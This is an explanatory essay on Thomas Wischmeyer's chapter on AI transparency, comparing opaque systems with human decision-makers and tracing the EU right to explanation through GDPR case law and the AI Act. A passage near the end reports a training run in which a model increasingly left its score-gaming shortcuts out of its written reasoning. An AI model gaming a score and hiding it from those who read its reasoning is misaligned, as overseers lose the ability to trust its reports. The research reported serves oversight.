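# Thomas Wischmeyer's "Artificial Intelligence and Transparency: Opening the Black Box"

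## What problem does the chapter address?

"Artificial Intelligence and Transparency: Opening the Black Box" is a 2020 book chapter by the German public lawyer Thomas Wischmeyer. He argues that writing transparency rules for AI is less difficult than many people assume, because courts and public authorities have long dealt with human decision-makers, who are also only partly transparent. He thinks lawmakers can learn from that experience what such rules can realistically achieve and which legal instruments they already have.

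The chapter concerns systems that help to decide who gets a loan, whose taxes an official audits or what a search engine shows first. Such a system is opaque when the person affected, and sometimes even an expert, cannot trace or understand how it reached a particular output. Opaque systems are popularly called "black boxes" because people can see what goes in and what comes out, but little in between. Transparency means that information about the system or the decision is available to someone who can use it. This includes explaining a single decision to one person and giving a regulator access to test data.

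### The author and his three texts

Wischmeyer works in public law, which governs what the state may do to its citizens and how it must justify itself to them. He taught at Bielefeld University when the book appeared. He is now professor of public and administrative law at Humboldt University of Berlin, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Thomas Wischmeyer*.

Wischmeyer's chapter on transparency is on pages 75 to 101 of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which he edited with Timo Rademacher. The book has sixteen chapters by legal scholars, some on general matters such as data protection and discrimination, others on single sectors such as finance, policing and tax. A complete Japanese translation of Wischmeyer's chapter, *人工知能と透明性*, appeared in 2022 with his consent.

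The chapter's forerunner was Wischmeyer's 66-page article *Regulierung intelligenter Systeme* ("Regulating intelligent systems"), published in a German public law journal in 2018. The article surveyed the regulation of AI as a whole and then turned to transparency as one of its most pressing problems. Many people at the time wanted a "right to explanation", which would entitle people affected by an automated decision to learn how or why it was reached. Wischmeyer replied that such a right, as its proponents conceived it, was neither feasible nor desirable. He wanted organisational structures and procedures through which competent authorities and courts could review machine decisions. The chapter is milder in tone. It includes individual rights to explanation and to information as two of five measures, and much of it discusses what must accompany them.

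The companion piece, *Künstliche Intelligenz und neue Begründungsarchitektur* ("Artificial intelligence and a new architecture of reason-giving"), is an open-access essay that began as a lecture in Hamburg in March 2020. German authorities must normally state the main factual and legal reasons for their decisions. Wischmeyer (2020) addresses the narrower question of what an official should write when part of the decision came from a system that the official cannot follow.

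### How a model can be opaque to its own designers

In a conventional program, a person writes the rules. A tax office's software might flag every return that claims more than a set sum for travel, and anyone who reads the rule knows why it flagged a given return. In machine learning, the designers choose the training examples, the type of model and the measure of success. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples well enough. Because nobody picks the individual weights, the designers may be able to describe the architecture and the training procedure in full and still be unable to tell a rejected applicant what counted against them.

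Wischmeyer writes that only the individual computations of an AI system are impenetrable. Specialists understand the methods and the architecture, since they draw up the plans and carry out the audits. His example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded system that authorities in several member states were testing at the time. An avatar questions travellers at the border, a camera films their answers, and software searches their facial expressions and statements for patterns typical of deception. The engineers know how they built the system, but when it classes an answer as deceptive, neither the traveller nor the border guard can find out which features decided the result.

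The 2018 article draws finer distinctions, based on who is trying to understand what. According to its abridged Chinese version, Wischmeyer's *人工智能系统的规制* (2021), laypeople struggle to understand even a system's basic structure, while experts can describe the architecture of the algorithm and the structure of the database. But even experts can hardly predict a particular decision of a system that keeps learning, or reconstruct it afterwards. They can, however, record the decisions and their effects and then check whether some group bore a disproportionate burden. Experts may therefore be able to check a system's decisions in aggregate even when they can't explain a single one, and much of Wischmeyer's optimism depends on this.

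The difficulty is more serious for some types of model than for others. For a loan application, a decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above a certain level or whether there are earlier defaults, and anyone with access to the tree can follow the path that led to a refusal. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so an analyst can see how much each input moved the score. In a neural network, the inputs pass through layers of weighted sums, and the effect of any one input depends on the values of the others. Wischmeyer concedes that even someone with complete information about the network will not get a simple chain of causes from it, only a probability function over a large number of weighted variables. He also mentions that the police of North Rhine-Westphalia built their crime-forecasting system with decision trees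 instead of neural networks, which suggests that an authority has some choice in how opaque its tools are.

Wischmeyer is less concerned about the quantity of data, because fully deterministic programs also process more variables than a person can follow, and auditors can automate part of their work. Systems that keep learning while in use are a harder problem. User feedback keeps changing their weights, so a factor that produced one result today may produce another next month, and any explanation holds only for a moment. He argues that such a snapshot can still be valuable if the law also requires operators to keep records.

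The chapter offers rather thin evidence that auditing works in practice. Wischmeyer points to the testing tools that the software industry has developed over decades, and to one recent case in which the reinsurer Munich Re and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence examined a start-up that used AI to detect fraudulent online payments. They checked its data, algorithms, statistical models and IT infrastructure, and the start-up then obtained insurance. But Wischmeyer also cites the lawyer Andrew Tutt's report that specialists at IBM and Tesla had been unable to reconstruct why their own systems malfunctioned. These cases are compatible, because an audit can establish that a system is reliable in general without explaining why it failed on a particular day.

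### Complexity, lack of expertise and secrecy

Public debate often confuses this technical opacity with other obstacles. Jenna Burrell, an American scholar of information technology, separated them in a 2016 article that Wischmeyer cites, "How the machine 'thinks'". Some opacity is deliberate, because a company or state agency keeps its system secret. Some exists because most people lack the specialist skill to read code. The rest comes from the mismatch between machine learning's mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason and interpret. Wischmeyer uses Burrell's definition of opacity and discusses the same obstacles in his own order.

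The most common obstacle to understanding AI systems is a lack of expertise. Wischmeyer observes that most people, including most public officials, cannot analyse even a very simple learning algorithm. The IT industry is so specialised that even trained computer scientists may not fully understand the methods used in a complex system. But other people do have the relevant knowledge, so a layperson who cannot read the code can consult an expert. Wischmeyer insists that scientists understand the technology and logic behind AI as a whole far better than they understand environmental change or financial markets.

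Wischmeyer distinguishes two motives for secrecy, where the operator has the information but declines to share it. Strategic secrecy preserves an advantage, as when a firm hides its scoring formula from competitors or a tax office hides its criteria from people who would otherwise arrange their returns around them. German tax law expressly lets the authorities withhold details of their risk-management systems if publication could endanger the equal and lawful collection of taxes. Fiduciary secrecy protects what people have disclosed in confidence, such as personal data used to train a model. Wischmeyer accepts both interests as legitimate but rejects blanket exemptions for either, and he thinks a tax rule that prevents all external review goes too far.

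Wischmeyer also ranks the obstacles to transparency differently from much of the literature. He argues that the main obstacle for someone who wants information about a system is the operator's legitimate interest in secrecy, more than any technical limit on knowledge. That seems right for a regulator checking whether a credit-scoring system performs as its operator claims, since the regulator mostly needs access. It is less convincing for an applicant who asks why they were refused credit, because even if a court orders the company to open its files, the applicant can't read the reasons for the decision from a neural network's weights.

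### The calls for transparency, 2016 to 2018

The chapter responds to a wave of policy papers on AI. Wischmeyer lists, among others, reports and statements from the US National Science and Technology Council in 2016, the European Parliament in 2017, and the British House of Lords and Singapore's data protection authority in 2018. The papers shared the premise that people who regulate AI systems, use them or are affected by their decisions should understand the technology adequately. Opening the black box was meant to reveal harms, above all intrusions into users' privacy and bias against particular groups.

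The 2018 article shows why such harms are hard to see from outside. Wischmeyer points out that even if designers bar a crime-forecasting system from using data on religion, it may still link crime to certain districts. If most residents of those districts belong to one religious community, the system is still biased against that community. Systems can also make mistakes, since some products sold as AI rest on poor data and every statistical model produces some false alarms and some misses. People who do not realise that a system shaped a decision cannot connect the harm with it, let alone prove the connection in court, so existing rights against discrimination or misuse of data are of little practical use to them.

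Legislators and officials had begun to turn the general demand into concrete proposals, and Wischmeyer collects a number of them:

- Germany's freedom-of-information commissioners wanted public and private operators to disclose the logic of their systems, the classifiers and weights applied to the input data, and the level of expertise of the people running them.
- A task force of the German state justice ministers proposed a general duty to tell the public when an automated system is in use.
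- The European Commission drafted a rule under which online platforms would have to disclose how they rank the businesses that sell through them.
- Investment firms in Germany had been under a duty since January 2018 to give notice if they engaged in algorithmic trading.
- A bill in New York City went as far as the publication of source code.

These proposals have little in common beyond the word transparency. Source code on a website is useful to a programmer with time to read it. A notice that a system is in use only lets a citizen know that there is something to ask about. A statistician may learn a great deal from a list of weights that means nothing to the person who was refused credit. The proposals also bind different parties, and a duty that is natural for a public agency may need special justification when it falls on a private firm with rights of its own. Wischmeyer and Rademacher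 describe the same situation in AI regulation generally, where many people believe that something needs to be done but it is far less clear what. Wischmeyer asks how to translate the call for transparency into reasonable regulation.

Wischmeyer identifies three criticisms in the literature of efforts to make AI transparent. Some writers argue that meaningful transparency rules must fail for technical reasons, because the decision processes are inherently opaque. Others, including Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, question the assumption that seeing inside a system makes it possible to hold anyone accountable. A third group thinks transparency is the wrong goal and prefers to speak of explainability, intelligibility or foreseeability. Wischmeyer finds the debate over these terms somewhat murky.

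Wischmeyer concedes to critics that source code means little to a layperson and that a disclosure law does not by itself guarantee accountability. But he thinks accountability is impossible without transparency. For public bodies, the demand for transparency follows from democracy and the rule of law, since Germany's Federal Constitutional Court expects citizens to be able to see and understand how the state reaches its decisions. In private markets, transparency rules can lower the cost of entry and correct harmful imbalances of information between businesses and consumers.

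Wischmeyer's own proposal starts from the purposes that the information should serve. One is to give citizens, the media, parliaments, regulators and courts enough knowledge to review decisions or hold the decision-maker to account, each in their own way. The other is to give the people directly affected what he calls a sense of agency, so that they can respond to a decision, for instance by contesting it. Lawmakers can serve these purposes by providing access to information about the system and its operation, or by requiring the operator to explain its decisions to the people concerned.

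Wischmeyer also sees explainability as primarily a problem for institutions, because regulators and courts lack the resources to process even the information that operators can already supply. Computer scientists, by contrast, were treating it as a design problem to be solved with better software. He warns lawmakers against aiming for complete transparency, which he considers neither possible nor desirable. He draws this lesson from the law's long effort to work out what goes on in people's minds.

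## How does Wischmeyer compare opaque machines with human decision-makers?

Wischmeyer writes in the abstract of his 2018 article that human decision-making is also obscure and almost never fully explainable. A judge cannot say how far tiredness affected a sentence, and a tax inspector may not know why one return looked suspicious and the next did not. A note in the chapter quotes the novelist Stanisław Lem, who describes every human being as a device that others can use without knowing its algorithm. Courts and authorities have still been able to decide about people's money and liberty for centuries because officials have to give reasons that others can check. This is much less demanding than fully explaining how they reached their decisions.

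### Producing a decision and justifying it

German lawyers distinguish between the process that produces a decision (*Herstellung*) and the way the decision-maker presents and justifies it (*Darstellung*). In *Künstliche Intelligenz und neue Begründungsarchitektur*, Wischmeyer traces the popularity of this distinction to the first debate about automating public administration, to which the sociologist Niklas Luhmann contributed a book in 1966.

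Suppose an official refuses a licence for a bar after reading the file and talking to a colleague. The official also disliked the applicant's manner and wanted to finish before lunch. In the letter to the applicant, the official writes only that the street is residential, that the statute prohibits noisy businesses on residential streets and that this bar would be noisy. A causal explanation of the decision would have to include the dislike if it influenced the result, while a statement of reasons has to show why the authority thinks the facts satisfy the statute. Wischmeyer complains that people often overlook this difference. Officials usually leave such motives out of their letters, and he considers the letters sufficient without them.

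Wischmeyer gives several grounds for requiring such letters. An official who has to write down reasons must argue for the result and face the arguments against it. The duty also ties the administration to legislation. Statutes are often open to more than one reading, so an official who applies one partly decides what it means, and having to set out the argument reminds the official to use the recognised legal methods. The letter also helps the applicant judge whether a challenge is worthwhile and gives a court something to review. The EU's Court of Justice has required reasons clear enough for both purposes. In a note, Wischmeyer adds that although duties to give reasons mainly bind public authorities, the same functions matter when private parties decide.

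Wischmeyer rules out reasons that, however plausible, merely decorate a decision. He calls this "façade legitimation", a phrase he borrows from the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross. He also mentions that, on the prevailing view in Germany, officials satisfy the duty to give reasons even if their reasons are objectively wrong, provided these were the reasons that moved them. So the law requires some connection between the letter and the official's actual thinking, though officials need not disclose all of that thinking. This makes the separation between producing a decision and justifying it less clean than the bar example suggests, and Wischmeyer himself says that the two interact.

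### When software supplies the finding

Wischmeyer argues that an opaque machine's role in a decision can matter even when officials need not disclose how they reached it. He uses the example of iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded lie-detection system for border crossings.

Wischmeyer imagines a statute that allows the authorities to turn back a traveller who deceives them. iBorderCtrl would help to establish that deception, whereas software that only sorted the queue would not affect the guard's reasons for a refusal. The guard would have to write that the traveller tried to deceive the authorities, and could support this only by saying that the software classed the traveller's face and statements as deceptive. Because the guard could not explain that classification, the technical gap would also be a gap in the legal reasons.

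This problem does not depend on full automation. The developers of iBorderCtrl did not plan to let it refuse entry without human supervision. In 2020, German authorities mostly used AI at earlier stages, such as forecasting crime, monitoring video, or analysing records of asylum interviews for the security services. Their fully automated procedures, in tax and vehicle registration, ran on conventional rules as far as Wischmeyer knew. Even so, he disagrees with lawyers who concluded that AI was not yet an issue for administrative law. An official who receives a warning from an opaque system has to decide what to write about it. People also tend to accept what a machine suggests, so even a system with an officially advisory role may in practice determine the outcome.

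### The border guard's hunch

The obvious objection to using such a system is that a statement of reasons concerns one person's case, and evidence that the software is usually right does not show why it flagged this traveller's answer. Wischmeyer accepts that some legal provisions support the objection, including the constitutional right to be heard in court and Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions.

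Wischmeyer only partly accepts the common argument that human officials are no more transparent than AI systems because they have hidden agendas, can be lazy and may discriminate. An official can answer questions about the particular case and clear up at least part of what happened. People must also assume that an official's logic is in principle comparable to their own, because no human community could exist unless its members assumed they could understand one another. They cannot assume this comparability with an AI system, at least for now.

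Wischmeyer calls the difference between humans and machines convincing in theory, but argues that in practice people would experience it as one of degree. He asks what a complete statement of reasons would look like if a guard, without software, had concluded that a traveller was lying. The guard may have noticed a pause or a glance but be unable to put the impression into words. Rules on keeping files and giving access to them help little, because guards cannot record reasons they do not know. People can also lie about their motives, which Wischmeyer treats as the human counterpart of the machine's incomprehensibility.

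A guard who turns back members of one ethnic group more often than other people will seldom admit it, and each refusal may look reasonable by itself. Investigators usually find the bias only by documenting many cases and looking for a pattern. They can test an AI system for bias in the same way.

Wischmeyer adds two everyday comparisons in his footnotes. A police officer who uses a breathalyser generally cannot explain how it works and relies on other people having tested it. When a committee makes a decision, attempts to reconstruct the "real" causes soon fail, because the discussion develops its own momentum, which depends on chance events.

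The argument about bias is persuasive, but it is less clear that the comparison holds for a traveller who wants to contest the decision. If the guard says that the traveller gave two different hotel names, the traveller can produce the booking and a court can check it, whatever the guard's real motive was. A machine's classification of "deceptive" gives the traveller nothing comparable to rebut. Wischmeyer himself says that reasons are given partly so that people can defend themselves, and a guard's incomplete answer may serve that purpose better than a machine's accurate score. His reply is strongest when the guard also has only a hunch to offer.

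### Traceability as an ideal

Wischmeyer concludes from this comparison that the demand to make every decision traceable was always a "regulative idea" more than a strict rule. The term comes from Kant and means an ideal that guides people even though they never fully reach it. He warns against dismissing such an ideal as an illusion, because it sets the direction in which practice should develop. Designers should therefore make AI systems as traceable as they can, and legislators should push them to do so.

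Wischmeyer calls the resulting set of measures a "new architecture of reason-giving". It combines disclosure duties with expert supervision, to the extent that these can serve the purposes statements of reasons have served until now. Legislators can also write more precise statutes. Wischmeyer quotes the lawyer Hanno Kube's rule of thumb that the more opaque the procedure remains, the more clearly the decision must follow from the statute. But he admits that, with the technology of 2020, people can only learn from these measures how reliable a system is in general, and individual decisions stay as opaque as before.

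The constitutional court of the German state of Saarland refused to accept such a substitute in July 2019, in a case about speed cameras. The national metrology institute had tested the cameras, found them reliable in general and approved them, although the cameras deleted certain raw data as soon as they had calculated a speed. The lower courts accepted this. The constitutional court held that a driver must in principle be able to check the individual measurement, however small the penalty. It reasoned that telling citizens that everything is surely in order would turn them into objects of the state.

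Wischmeyer thinks the court turned an ideal into a rule too quickly. The court relied on a Federal Constitutional Court decision that required every essential step of an election using voting machines to be open to public scrutiny. He admires that decision but doubts that it fits ordinary administration, because elections are exceptionally sensitive. He prefers a comparison with the flat-rate rules that authorities use in mass procedures such as tax and welfare. There, too, people must sometimes accept a generalisation about their group that they cannot rebut in their own case. The legislature has to authorise such rules and has less freedom to do so where fundamental rights are at stake, so they suit welfare law better than criminal law.

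Wischmeyer proposes a similar case-by-case assessment for AI. Legislators and courts should ask how badly the missing explanation harms the individual, including through unintended side effects, what the system contributes to private and public interests, and how far the other safeguards compensate for the missing explanation. He concedes that clear standards for this assessment do not yet exist. He considers a general ban a capitulation because it would leave an important technology to the private sector, but he could accept losing some applications, such as intelligent video surveillance.

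The difference between the speed cameras and neural networks matters more than Wischmeyer allows. He notes that the gap in the Saarland case came from missing data, not AI, but he sees no essential difference for his purposes. Yet the manufacturer could have stored the data, and an expert could then have recalculated the speed. With a neural network, the operator can store every input and weight, and an expert can rerun the case and get the same result, but still not learn why the system classed the answer as deceptive. A court could therefore accept the network if it wanted only a repeatable calculation, but not if it wanted one it could understand.

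### Machines that write legal reasons

Wischmeyer separately considers whether a machine could write the legal argument as well as supply a fact for it, and he finds no objection in principle. German law requires a defensible argument by recognised methods, and the moral status of whoever produces it is irrelevant. He compares an AI system that assembles arguments from earlier cases to a poor official who copies passages from similar decisions without understanding the subject. That is hardly ideal, but it happens, and the result still counts as a statement of reasons if the argument is basically sound.

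In 2020 Wischmeyer thought that machines could manage legal reasoning only in trivial cases. Harder cases require someone to choose between readings of an open-ended statute and to decide which facts and consequences matter, and he wrote that the technology reached its limit roughly where legal method proper began. His estimate of that limit is out of date, since today's language models can draft an argued legal text on request, but his worry about skipping the argument still applies. If an authority gave up legal reasoning in a difficult case because its software could not provide it, the decision would in effect pass to the software or its designers. Wischmeyer argues that more information about the system would not fix this, because the problem would then be one of legitimacy rather than transparency.

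### Has machine opacity begun to shrink?

Wischmeyer allowed that machines might not always be incomprehensible. He thought researchers might one day find mathematical methods that translate easily between human and machine pattern recognition. Such methods would somewhat weaken his main concession, that people and machines lack a common logic.

Some later research points that way. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the individual units of neural networks, called neurons, are mostly understandable. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023 a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the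 neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and others dispute it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. The number of neurons is a further difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per word or word fragment to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if researchers could label all of these neurons,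 an official would need a much shorter explanation to put in a letter.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the commensurable logic that Wischmeyer found missing. But the written reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to safety for that model. The model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. At the start, the model failed to mention about 11.2% of the shortcuts it took to get a better score. By the end, it failed to mention about 36.4%, and words associated with such shortcuts had become 61% rarer. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as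 often at the end as at the beginning.

Wischmeyer contrasts the human ability to lie with the incomprehensibility of machines. A model that writes fluent reasons but leaves out the shortcut it used presents both problems, and an official who copied those reasons into a decision would risk creating the façade that Wischmeyer rules out. Google's researchers found the omissions by comparing what the model did with what it wrote across many cases, much as Wischmeyer says investigators find a guard's prejudice.

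## Does EU data protection law give a right to an explanation, and would one help?

The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation when an automated system makes a decision about them. The ruling followed almost a decade of dispute over a few words in the GDPR. Wischmeyer was a sceptic in that dispute, but the right the Court recognised is narrower than the one he argued against.

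### The disputed wording

The GDPR places its duties on "controllers", the companies and authorities that decide why and how to use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Controllers may still automate such decisions where a contract makes this necessary, a statute authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not contain the word "explanation".

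Articles 13 to 15 require controllers to give people information when collecting data from them (Article 13), within a month of getting their data elsewhere (Article 14), and whenever they ask (Article 15). If controllers make automated decisions covered by Article 22, they must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. For a borrower who was refused a loan, this could mean the logic of the scoring system in general or the logic that led to their own refusal.

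Recital 71 is clearer, and its safeguards include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". It has less legal force because it is a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the law's articles, but recitals create no duties of their own.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, concluded from the GDPR's phrase "the logic involved" that the regulation would in effect create such a right. They thought an explanation must at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that someone could tell which features matter most or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant. They expected this to be hardest for neural networks and saw it as a task for computer scientists.

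In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *International Data Privacy Law* with an article whose title denied that the GDPR contained any such right. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached one decision, and found a binding duty only for the former. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell repeated the argument in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The legislators had mentioned an explanation in a recital but left it out of the list of safeguards in Article 22. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to inform people before the processing starts, when there is no decision to explain yet. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell read Article 15 the same way because it has the same wording, and guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities supported this reading. They did not welcome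 the result, because controllers need not identify the records that influenced a decision, and a person looking for an error might therefore have to check tens of thousands of items.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person who receives it, usually someone without technical training, can understand it well enough to use their other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate the system from the decision so neatly. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, a person who fully understands the system and knows the input can work out why it made the decision.

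Their reading fits Article 15 better, because people can make a request under it after the decision. But even the designers of a neural network do not fully understand it, so the argument about deriving the decision works best for simple models.

German courts had required little disclosure. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case (VI ZR 156/13) brought by a woman who was at first denied a car loan because of an incorrect credit report. Under the German data protection law of the time, the court accepted a brief description of how the scoring system was built. The agency had to explain only in the abstract how a high score relates to the chance of getting credit. Wischmeyer cites the ruling and notes that scholars held many different views on what controllers must disclose about the logic involved.

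On the law as it stood, Wischmeyer stressed the narrow scope of Article 22 and attributed to others the view that the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. His 2018 article mainly argued that the right its proponents wanted was neither feasible nor desirable, which is a claim about what the law should be. A later judgment that finds a right to explanation in the GDPR can settle the legal question without refuting that claim.

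### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank approves loan applications that score at least 500 points. Each applicant starts with 400. The bank adds 5 points for every €1,000 of annual income, subtracts 4 for every €1,000 of existing debt, and subtracts 30 for every missed payment. Anna earns €30,000, owes €10,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 400 + 150 − 40 − 30 = 480, so the bank refuses her application.

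A causal explanation would give Anna this sum, perhaps with an account of how the bank derived the points from past loans. A counterfactual explanation would describe what could have changed the result. An income of €34,000 or debts of €5,000 would have been enough to reach 500, and without the missed payment she would have scored 510. A statement of reasons would start from the legal standard and would not have to mention the score. If a statute allows banks to lend only to people who are likely to repay, the bank might write that it doubts Anna would repay because her income is modest in relation to her debts and she recently missed a payment.

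Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. Anna could discover this from the sum, the statement of reasons, or the counterfactual about the missed payment. But if the bank tells her only about the €34,000, the information will be true but won't reveal the mistake. If the payment is hers and she thinks one missed payment should not count against anyone, the statement of reasons is the most useful of the three, because it gives her an argument to answer.

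The sum is short enough to print in a letter only because the bank's formula is so simple. In a neural network, a missed payment might lower the score by 30 points at Anna's income, by 10 points at twice that income, and by some other amount for people who have recently moved. "A missed payment lowers the score by 30 points" would be easy to understand and true for Anna, but false for many other customers. A complete account would be accurate but unreadable. Wischmeyer documents this trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility in the chapter's notes. He quotes the computer scientist Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who thought it unreasonable to expect any user to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to it, even if the user can inspect every weight.

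Wachter and colleagues add that a simplified account also has to hold for a certain range of cases. They compare it to showing a driver which way is north, which is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may turn back on itself. In their example, a curve with a single input, one simplified model predicted a score of −10 where the true score was 91.5.

### Counterfactual explanations and their limits

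Wachter and colleagues wanted to avoid this trade-off by explaining less. Their method leaves the trained model as it is and looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce the desired result. In mathematical terms, it searches for changed data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the changed data, y′ is the score the person wants, and d measures how far the changed data are from the person's real data, x. The number λ sets how much a gap between f(x′) and y′ matters, and the computer raises λ until the two scores are close enough.

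To calculate d, they suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. If half the bank's customers have incomes within €10,000 of the median and debts within €5,000 of it, then €4,000 more income counts as a change of 0.4 for Anna and €5,000 less debt counts as 1, so the program would suggest the higher income first. Adding up changes this way also tends to produce answers that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

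The applicant does not need to understand the model, and the bank discloses little about it, so they thought controllers could give counterfactuals to anyone who asked. That would include people who got the decision they wanted and people whose decision was only partly automated, which goes well beyond what they believed the GDPR required. A bank could also promise to grant the loan if the applicant met the stated condition within a set time. Without that promise the advice is less dependable, because the bank may retrain its model, or the applicant may have to change jobs to earn more, which would alter something else the model considers.

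The authors' own experiment shows how much an explanation depends on the measure of distance. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. Then they asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. One white student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. Under a crude measure of distance, the answer was a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible, and an exam score of 45.9. Under a measure adjusted for the spread of each feature, the answer for the same student was 3.5 and 33.1. A company that chooses the measure therefore has some control over what it tells applicants, and could steer them away from embarrassing factors.

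In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's output depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part, because it shows only some of the factors behind the decision.

Wischmeyer records the main limits of counterfactual explanations in the chapter's notes, quoting those who proposed them. Counterfactuals may not be enough where people need to know how a system works or what its rationale was, and they do not supply the statistical evidence needed to test a system for racial bias. A simulation by Goodman and Flaxman shows this kind of bias. They created groups of 500 borrowers who all had a 95% chance of repaying. A cautious lender approved people only if it could be confident that their chance was above 90%. All the white borrowers got loans, but non-white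 borrowers got none whenever they made up less than 30% of the group, because the lender had less data on them. If such a lender told a refused borrower to earn more, the borrower would have no reason to suspect the bias that a comparison of approval rates would immediately reveal.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The first of two judgments, on 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to disclose the logic behind the score, and the bank could not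 explain it to applicants because it would not know it.

This widened a provision that Wischmeyer and many others had considered narrow. It also reduced the importance of having a human formally sign the refusal, at least where that human mostly follows the score.

The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), followed on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court read Article 15 as giving the customer a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result it reached. The controller must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might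 be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where disclosure would endanger trade secrets. A controller that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

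The German approach of 2014 is hard to reconcile with this ruling, since an abstract remark about high scores does not tell anyone which principles the agency applied to their data. The ruling largely supports Selbst and Powles on the law. Wischmeyer's claim about feasibility holds up better, because the Court did not require a complete causal account, which would be impossible. Its solution for secrets also relies on authorities and courts, as he wanted. The ruling is still difficult to apply to neural networks, because a bank that uses one can compute counterfactuals for Anna but may not itself know on what principles the network combined her data.

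### Article 86 of the AI Act

Legislators have since written an explicit right to an explanation into the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. Article 86 applies when a company or authority bases a decision on output from certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

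Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be fully automated. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes lie detectors and similar tools at borders. A traveller could therefore use Article 86 if a guard turned them back partly because of a system like iBorderCtrl. But the guard might satisfy it by explaining that the software flagged the traveller's answers and that this counted heavily in the decision. Article 86 does not clearly require anyone to find out why the software flagged those answers, which is the gap that worried Wischmeyer.

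Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, as part of a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament approved changes to the Act in June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted them on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The Commission's proposal postponed the provisions that define which systems count as high-risk, but did not explicitly postpone Article 86. Under that proposal, a refused borrower would have had the right since August but could still face the objection that no system yet falls under it.

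### The planned changes to the GDPR

A separate part of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, but it was not yet law in December 2026. The member states agreed their position on 21 October. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that final negotiations must wait for Parliament to agree its own position. Rudl (2026) expected Parliament to do so in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Meanwhile, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 apply in their existing form.

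The Commission had wanted Article 22 to list the conditions under which controllers may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted to restrict the right of access to requests made for data protection purposes. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this restriction. It could matter a great deal to someone like Anna, who might ask for an explanation mainly because she wants the loan.

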